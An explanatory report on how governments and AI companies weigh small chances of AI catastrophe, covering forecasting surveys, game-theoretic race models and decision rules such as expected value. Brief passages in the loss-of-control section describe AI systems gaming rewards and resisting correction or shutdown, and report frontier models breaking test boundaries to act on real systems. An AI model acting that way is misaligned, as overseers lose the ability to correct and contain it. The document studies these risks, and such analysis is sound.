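# How states and companies decide about low-probability catastrophic risks from advanced AI

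## The decision and the parties who face it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and some of them aim to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many people who build or govern frontier AI expect large gains in medicine, science and economic growth. Some of them also think the next few steps in AI development carry a small or moderate chance of an immense disaster.

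A company or government that takes this warning seriously has four broad options. It can race, which means continuing at full speed and accepting the added risk. This is also what happens if nobody makes a decision. It can slow down, either by pausing (stopping capability development for a time) or by pacing (holding development to a speed that safety work can match). It can bargain with its rivals so that they slow down too. Or it can act against a rival's project through export controls, sabotage or force.

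The physicist Arthur Compton faced an early version of this choice in 1942, when scientists working towards the American atomic bomb asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 American security practitioners, Compton had to estimate the probability and then decide whether to proceed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his view that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The project went ahead after physicists calculated that ignition was practically impossible, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Several rival companies and at least two rival governments are also making the AI decision at once, whereas Compton's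 colleagues worked inside one government project.

### Small chances and very large losses

A tail risk is an unlikely outcome with very large losses, at the far end of a probability distribution. Suppose one technology causes 1,000 accidents every year, each killing one person, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10 million people and otherwise harms nobody. The expected value, which is the sum of every possible outcome multiplied by its probability, is 1,000 deaths a year for both.

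Regulators can count the deaths that the first technology steadily causes and check whether the number is falling. The second would have about a 99.5% chance of causing no deaths in fifty years, so its owners would learn almost nothing about its risk from a clean record.

A distribution of losses is fat-tailed when the chance of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. Human height, by contrast, is thin-tailed, because nobody is tall enough to change the average much. If disasters ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the expected loss as the step below it, and most of the expected loss comes from events too rare for anyone to have seen. Nobody knows whether losses from AI are fat-tailed, because no AI disaster on that scale has happened.

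So the usual advice to wait for better evidence has a drawback. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, writes that policymakers can either act early on incomplete information or wait for more evidence while the risks keep changing. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argue that governments should at least prepare now, whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology, because leaders rarely choose their crises. They cite the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their argument supports only planning for a bad outcome, which costs much less than stopping development to prevent one.

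### Three routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this could happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act differently once it is in use. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction even if it is not hostile to people.

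The likelihood of this is still disputed, but part of the mechanism has already occurred. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe how several frontier models broke through the boundaries of their tests and acted against real computer systems in July and August 2026.

Misuse can happen without any failure of control. The AI does what its user asks, and the user wants to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Press accounts often cover only these two dangers, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) did in September.

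The third route is war between powers. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have historically started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and superintelligence might look like such an advantage. Governments also cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two sides could each enter a crisis expecting to win. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status China and the United States already dispute. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to picture either attacking the other over data centres whose danger is still theoretical. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, also doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. Even if he is right, a government might still strike in a crisis because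 it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail.

A party cannot reduce one of these risks without affecting the others. A government that speeds up AI development to keep a rival from overtaking it leaves less time for the work that keeps AI under control. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would be strong enough to defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, losing control of it would threaten the winner as much as anyone else. They add that even if the system stayed under control, whoever ran it could gain enough power at home to end democratic government.

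### What counts as a catastrophe

People who give a probability of "catastrophe" often mean very different events. California's *SB 53* (2025), a state law on frontier AI developers, sets a low threshold because it is meant to make companies assess and report risks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about two much larger events, mass death and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, used another threshold in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

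| Source | Loss that counts | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident involving a frontier model |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, catastrophe question | More than 10 million deaths | AI is the cause; before 2050 |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | Over five years, deaths among more than a tenth of those living when the period began (roughly 800 million people today) | Separate questions for AI and for all causes |
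| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, extinction question | Everyone | AI is the cause; within 50 years |

The threshold in the second row is 200,000 times the death toll in the first. Forecasters give lower probabilities to the more severe events. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance to an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 5% chance to the 10% catastrophe even if AI progresses rapidly.

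The California definition also covers fewer kinds of risk. The model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, commit a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It covers misuse and loss of control fairly well but leaves out most of the ways an AI race could end in war.

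Some definitions of catastrophe do not require deaths. In a survey of 272 experts, reported in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses no numbers and defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and that states at first mismanage or cannot manage. It defines an existential event as one that overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. The distinction matters because a party can learn from a catastrophe it survives.

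### Who decides, and what each can do

AI companies have the most direct control because they choose which models to train, how long to test them, and whether to release them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release. Companies can also ask governments for rules that bind their competitors, and the heads of several companies called for a slowdown that same year. But companies cannot sign treaties or inspect foreign data centres. FAS notes that private companies matter more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because they developed frontier AI, whereas nuclear weapons began inside governments.

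The United States can regulate those firms, fund them, or cut off their customers. On June 12, 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It could also enter the AI race itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches human abilities in every domain. President Trump's position in September 2026 was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States also has military and cyber options that no company has, and it can negotiate.

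China has the same kinds of options but much less private investment in AI. In 2025 that investment came to about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures cited by Brookings, a Washington think tank, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If it came to fear an American lead, it could spend more, steal the weights of American models (the numbers that make up a trained model), or attack the infrastructure that supports them. It could also offer to hold back if the United States did the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition, which neither could create alone,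 to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research.

Middle powers are states with diplomatic or economic weight but no leading frontier AI developer. They would suffer in a global disaster without having controlled the project that caused it. Brookings concludes that no coalition of them could match American spending, and suggests that they concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and control matter more than price. They can align with one superpower, which Chatham House, a London policy institute, calls a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. A few have leverage over the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Middle powers can also jointly press both superpowers for limits.

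### How one party's choice depends on another's

Expected value gives a first way to compare the options. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is close to building superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can keep control, which leaves a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and it considers either result, Chinese dominance or a Chinese loss of control, just as bad. If each of these bad outcomes scores −100 and every other outcome scores 0, developing the system has an expected value of −10 and holding back has −20, so a government that puts its own survival first develops the system.

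The answer depends heavily on treating foreign dominance and human extinction as equally bad. Suppose that loss of control means extinction, that extinction scores −300 and dominance −100, and that a Chinese project would carry the same 10% risk of losing control. Continuing then scores −30 (a 10% chance of −300). Holding back scores −24 (a 2% chance of −300 plus an 18% chance of −100), so it becomes the better choice even though no one's estimate of the danger has changed.

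The 20% is also a problem because China's decision depends partly on what Beijing expects Washington to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such linked choices. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather be together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because whoever left would be alone.

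The table applies the idea to the United States and China, each of which can pause or race. The first number in each pair is the US payoff and the second is China's; higher is better. The coordination game uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, rearranged to match their verbal description. Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. The prisoner's dilemma column raises only the payoff from racing alone, from 2 to an illustrative 12.

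| Choices | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| US pauses, China races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| US races, China pauses | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China pauses, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by pausing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, though they could have had 10 each by pausing. A promise to pause would do little to change this, because each side would gain by breaking it.

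In a coordination game, each party does best by matching the other. Both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and mistrust is the obstacle to both pausing, the better of the two. With these payoffs, the United States should pause if it puts the chance that China will also pause above one in nine. This threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is a generous 10. If that payoff were 3, the game would still be a coordination game, but the threshold would rise to one in two.

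The dispute over racing is largely about which column of the table matches reality. Critics of a moratorium assume that a state which races alone comes out ahead. Katzke and Futerman answer that it would face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy, and so would do worse than if both states held back. Roussel and colleagues find that either view can be right, depending on how harmful a loss of control would be and how much more the winner gains than the runner-up. All of these models simplify by treating each country as one player with two choices. Bargaining can change the payoffs or how much the countries trust each other, for instance through inspections that let each side see what the other is training. The table also leaves out sabotage and force, which a party that expects to lose may use to stop the likely winner.

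The decision starts with the probability of a catastrophe, under a stated definition, and a rule for turning that probability into an action. It also depends on exposure, the share of a possible loss that falls on the party making the decision. Another factor is whether a shared danger is enough to hold rivals back, and how the answer changes with strategic position, meaning whether a party is ahead, level or behind, and by how much. The choices that companies, Washington, Beijing and the United Nations had made by December 2026 provide evidence for testing this reasoning, as do older cases such as nuclear crises, preventive strikes and other occasions when one party acted alone on its own judgment.

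## How the probability of an AI catastrophe is estimated

An insurer can price house fires from its own records, because thousands of houses burn every year. No AI disaster has come near the larger death tolls in the definitions above, so estimating the probability of such a disaster requires another method. Most published figures come from asking people, either in a survey or in a panel whose members explain their forecasts. Some researchers instead split the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, or write detailed scenarios for insurance specialists to price. All of these methods depend on human judgment, and nobody has been able to check any of them against a real catastrophe.

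### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023, and 15% of the people contacted took part. Every respondent had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. The sample sizes and most of the means below come from the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues.

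| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
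| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the long-run question, one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more.

People asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as people asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affects the answers. It affects them even more among people without technical training. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, from about 5% to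 about 1 in 15 million. The low answers came from people who had first seen example odds for other rare events.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a question adapted from the same survey and gave a median in the 40–60% band before the event began. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not a random sample, and the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues may not be one either. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of selection bias and found none large enough to change the results much. Only about a tenth of their respondents had thought extensively about AI's social impacts, which makes it less likely that people already worried about AI dominated the sample, but also means that most of the answers came from people who had not studied the question closely.

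The survey is good evidence that worry about extinction extends well beyond a few prominent researchers, but it gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 1% or 15%.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate). In its *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and think-tank researchers.

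The panel answered the catastrophe questions in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Its members had to imagine two worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

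| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To get a single number, a reader has to estimate how likely each scenario is. If the two were equally likely and nothing else were possible, the figure for 2050 would be 3%. If rapid progress had only a 10% chance, it would be 1.4%. The panel has not provided these probabilities in a usable form. An earlier round asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario had been closest to what happened, and their average answer was 23%. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that this is a forecast of what panellists will say rather than the probability of the scenario, and the Institute changed its wording to make this clear.

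Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. They also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If AI made an engineered pandemic easier but the pandemic would have been possible without it, some forecasters would count it as an AI catastrophe and others would treat it as a separate danger. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow-progress scenario.

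Opinions vary widely around these medians. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The Institute later brought together 22 people, some sceptical and some worried about the risk, to find out why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, but the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. More discussion is unlikely to close this gap. Neither group can rely on its forecasting record to settle the disagreement, because skill at forecasting elections a few months ahead may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

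### Causal models and priced scenarios

A causal model breaks the question of how likely a catastrophe is into a chain of smaller questions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews work of this kind, including a model of the main pathways from superintelligence to catastrophe. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that developers build a sufficiently powerful system, a 40% chance that such a system has the wrong goals, a 50% chance that it then gets past its safeguards, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it after that. Multiplying these gives 8%. Other people can see exactly which step they dispute, but small changes to several steps can change the result a lot. Raising each of the last three figures by ten percentage points brings it to 14.4%. A model with only one route to catastrophe also gives too low an estimate, even if each step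 is right, because it omits the other routes.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, tackle the missing routes. Nobody can give a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of, so they want institutions to imagine disasters systematically and then price them. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Nothing like it had ever happened. Carpenter and colleagues would extend the exercise to AI and ask for probabilities as well as losses. Each round has five steps:

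1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes one detailed scenario. An example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a nerve agent and contaminates subway cars in New York.
2. Underwriters, the insurance specialists who price risks, estimate how likely the scenario is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for any disasters that really occur in the meantime.
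4. The agency multiplies the frequency of each kind of disaster by its average loss, and adds up the results for decision-makers.
5. The agency publishes the scenario and the new total, then starts on another scenario.

Suppose the underwriters expect an attack on the power grid once in 200 years, at a cost of $50 billion, and an engineered pandemic once in 10,000 years, at a cost of $20 trillion. The expected losses are $250 million and $2 billion a year. An analyst who counts only past events would estimate zero for both. Carpenter and colleagues allow that such an analyst might still include some risks that have only been imagined. If the analyst has a one in four chance of including each risk, the estimate is still about $1.7 billion a year too low on average.

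Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write disaster scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their probability, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster plausible is badly placed to judge its odds, and an overestimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay a useful technology. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story can read it sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero. In the mathematical model, though, this works because Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters make smaller errors about larger calamities. That assumption seems optimistic for AI, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest AI disasters.

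They acknowledge other weaknesses. Their model treats disasters as independent, but one newly discovered software flaw could lead to a string of attacks. An AI system with harmful goals might read the published scenarios and do something they don't cover, so some scenarios would have to stay secret. The total also leaves out disasters that nobody has imagined, and a long list of priced scenarios could make people forget that.

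### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's physicists could at least calculate whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller's early work suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy from that fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction across the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Hans Bethe, another of the project's leading physicists, never believed it and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

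The fullest surviving account of the physics is a report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946, a year after the first test. The wartime reasoning was probably similar. The three physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gain is larger. Where they were unsure, they assumed the more dangerous case, for example that every direct collision between two nitrogen nuclei would cause a reaction. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin became thin at extreme temperatures, but Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a passage explaining that reaching those temperatures would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The physicists still recommended further work, because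 their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Their report compares energies and gives no probability. The famous "three in a million" comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to the text that Discover quotes, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Later writers have often treated this limit as the calculated risk, and some have changed the number. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives "one in three million", which is nine times smaller.

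Compton may never have set such a limit. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all of igniting the atmosphere. Compton's remark about preferring Nazi slavery also comes from Buck's article. In Buck's account, Compton approved the test himself once the odds came out below the limit. Even if the details are wrong, a few physicists seem to have settled the question among themselves.

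### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculation like this one gives the risk only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much that condition can matter. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A report might estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but have a one in a thousand chance of relying on a flawed argument. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe might have a one in a thousand chance of happening. That possibility adds one in a million to the risk. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the published estimate, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

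The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals faced the same scrutiny as leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. An argument can also fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in its arithmetic.

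Physicists faced the same difficulty when critics asked whether the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which one physicist put the chance below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that small.

A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory provided one for the atmosphere in 1979, when they worked out what a planet would need for its air or oceans to explode. They found that the oceans would need twenty times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and that even then it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite them.

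For AI, the point about error applies mainly to people who think the risk is negligible, because doubt about an argument raises very small estimates but is no reason to raise large ones. Suppose a sceptic calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000 but admits a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. The sceptic's overall estimate should then be about 0.5%, fifty times the original. The same doubt would lower an estimate of 20% slightly, to 18.5%.

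### Whether the numbers are too soft to use

One objection to all these figures is that they are not really probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues make this objection well, though they still want to estimate the risks. A regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and can count the cases. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. With frontier AI, nobody can even list all the possible events. When an official quotes "5%", people may mistake a survey answer for a measurement.

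*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the objection that estimates of AI risk are not based on large statistical trials by citing the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its 1986 launch. The engineers who had warned against launching had no such trials to support them either. Risk managers often use rough, contested numbers drawn from expert opinion, and they have no alternative when a decision is unavoidable, since doing nothing is also a decision.

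A decision about whether to go ahead implies a judgment about the probability of catastrophe, even if the decision-maker refuses to give a number. Suppose a government judges that a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the benefits of going ahead would be good. If it goes by expected value, going ahead makes sense only when the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. A minister who calls the risk unknowable is still acting as if the probability were below 2% if they go ahead, or higher if they stop.

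That reply does not make a survey median trustworthy, but it does suggest trying a range of estimates. If the choice is the same at 0.1% and at 10%, a better estimate is unnecessary. In this example the choice changes, because a minister would go ahead using the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% but stop using the AI researchers' 5%.

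## Rules for turning a probability into a decision

A minister who would go ahead at a 0.38% risk of catastrophe but stop at 5% is using expected value to decide. A different rule could lead the minister to a different choice from the same estimate, and some rules need no estimate.

### Expected value

By expected value, a precaution is worth its cost when:

reduction in probability > cost of the precaution ÷ loss from the catastrophe

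Suppose delaying a powerful model would cost $1 trillion in lost benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. The delay is worth it if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

This formula uses only the change in risk, not its level. If the delay lowers the risk from 10% to 9.95%, it saves an expected $0.5 trillion, which is less than it costs. If it lowers the risk from 0.5% to 0.3%, it saves an expected $2 trillion. So someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can consistently oppose a delay that would achieve little, for example because a rival would release an equally dangerous model a month later, and someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can support a cheap test that removes part of the remaining risk. In the minister's case, the level of risk and the reduction were the same, because the 2% limit assumed that stopping would remove the whole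 risk.

Reductions in risk are also harder to estimate than the risks themselves. In surveys, AI researchers estimate how likely extinction is, not how much a six-month pause would reduce that likelihood. The formula also requires a figure for the loss. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, cites Judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for human extinction and notes that many other estimates are far higher.

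### Charles Jones's two models

Economists often avoid pricing humanity as a whole and start from what people will pay to lower their own risk of dying. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this approach to ask how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It makes sense to keep using the AI as long as:

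value of a year of life, in years of consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

Society should use the AI only while a year of life is worth less than 10 times what an average person consumes in a year. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this ratio rises. Society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10.

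How long society should use the AI depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare (a risk aversion of 1), society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period would be about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and society should never start.

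The second model has a single chance of extinction at the moment of adoption. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking, compared with never using the AI and growing at 2% a year:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
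| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because the welfare people get from consumption has an upper limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people can weigh extra years of life directly against the chance of losing the years they have. Halving the death rate, for example, would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

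Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the limit on acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. In the infinite-consumption case with a risk aversion of 2, it lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the limit from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future people would live longer too.

AI researchers' median answer of 5% is almost exactly the 4.9% limit in the table, so these models can support either choice. The case for a large gamble depends on the medical benefits, so it is much weaker if slower or narrower AI could deliver most of them. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree.

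A later paper takes the development of AI as given. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which American agencies value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The model gives society ten years to spend on safety before a single possible extinction:

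risk after spending = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending (1%), φ is the share of it that spending could remove (half), x is the amount spent and α is how effective the spending is. Jones sets α so that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, or over $4 trillion a year in the United States, to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

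Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very low or the money did too little to reduce it. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

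The effectiveness figure is the least certain part of the model. Safety research might not be able to absorb trillions of dollars, at least not quickly, and the first few billion would probably achieve much more than the last. The model is therefore stronger evidence for spending far above zero than for spending 8% or 16% of GDP.

### Unlimited losses and tiny probabilities

Expected value can fail as a decision rule when losses have no upper limit. If the probability of a disaster falls slowly enough as its size grows, each step up in size adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the expected loss is infinite.

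The economist Martin Weitzman (2008) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that standard assumptions can imply that society should give up almost all its income to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. He called this result the dismal theorem. In many economic models, each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, without limit, as people approach having nothing. The result follows if the probability of such outcomes falls too slowly as they become more severe. More data may not help, because records of ordinary years contain little information about the extremes.

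Phillips-Robins illustrates the problem using the warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Climate scientists estimate a 5% chance that it would exceed five degrees. If the distribution is thin-tailed, there is little chance of more than about six degrees, but if it is fat-tailed, the chance of more than ten degrees could be above 1%. The available evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

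William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. It requires a fat tail and no ceiling on the possible loss. Extinction seems to provide a ceiling, since people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits and so can't regard death as infinitely bad. But the answer depends on where the analyst puts the ceiling. In Jones's spending model, raising it to include one future generation increases the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the formal version. Nordhaus's reply does not refute those ideas, because an analysis that leaves out the worst outcomes can still miss most of the expected loss.

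A related objection is called Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. However little you believe the stranger, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better bet. By the same logic, anyone could stop the construction of a particle accelerator by saying it might destroy the Earth.

This reasoning is hard to reject without rejecting something sensible. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They would probably also accept another equally small cut in the odds for another huge increase in lives saved. After a million such cuts, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 22,000, and further cuts can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who refuses the final gamble has to explain which step was wrong.

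Phillips-Robins argues that larger claimed effects deserve more suspicion, because most claims of enormous effects turn out to be wrong. If the probability we assign to a claim falls faster than the promised payoff grows, a larger promise has a lower expected value.

The objection has little force against estimates of AI risk between 0.38% and 5%, since people insure against less likely events. It has more force against particular proposals, such as a research grant that might lower the risk by one in a billion, because a number that small is usually a guess. Supporters of racing to build advanced AI can make the same mistake when they justify any danger by a slight chance of unlimited abundance.

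### Rules that do without probabilities

Some decision rules compare outcomes without asking how likely they are. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what a party gets and the best it could have got had it known the future. The table applies both rules to an invented example in which a disaster is as bad as success is good.

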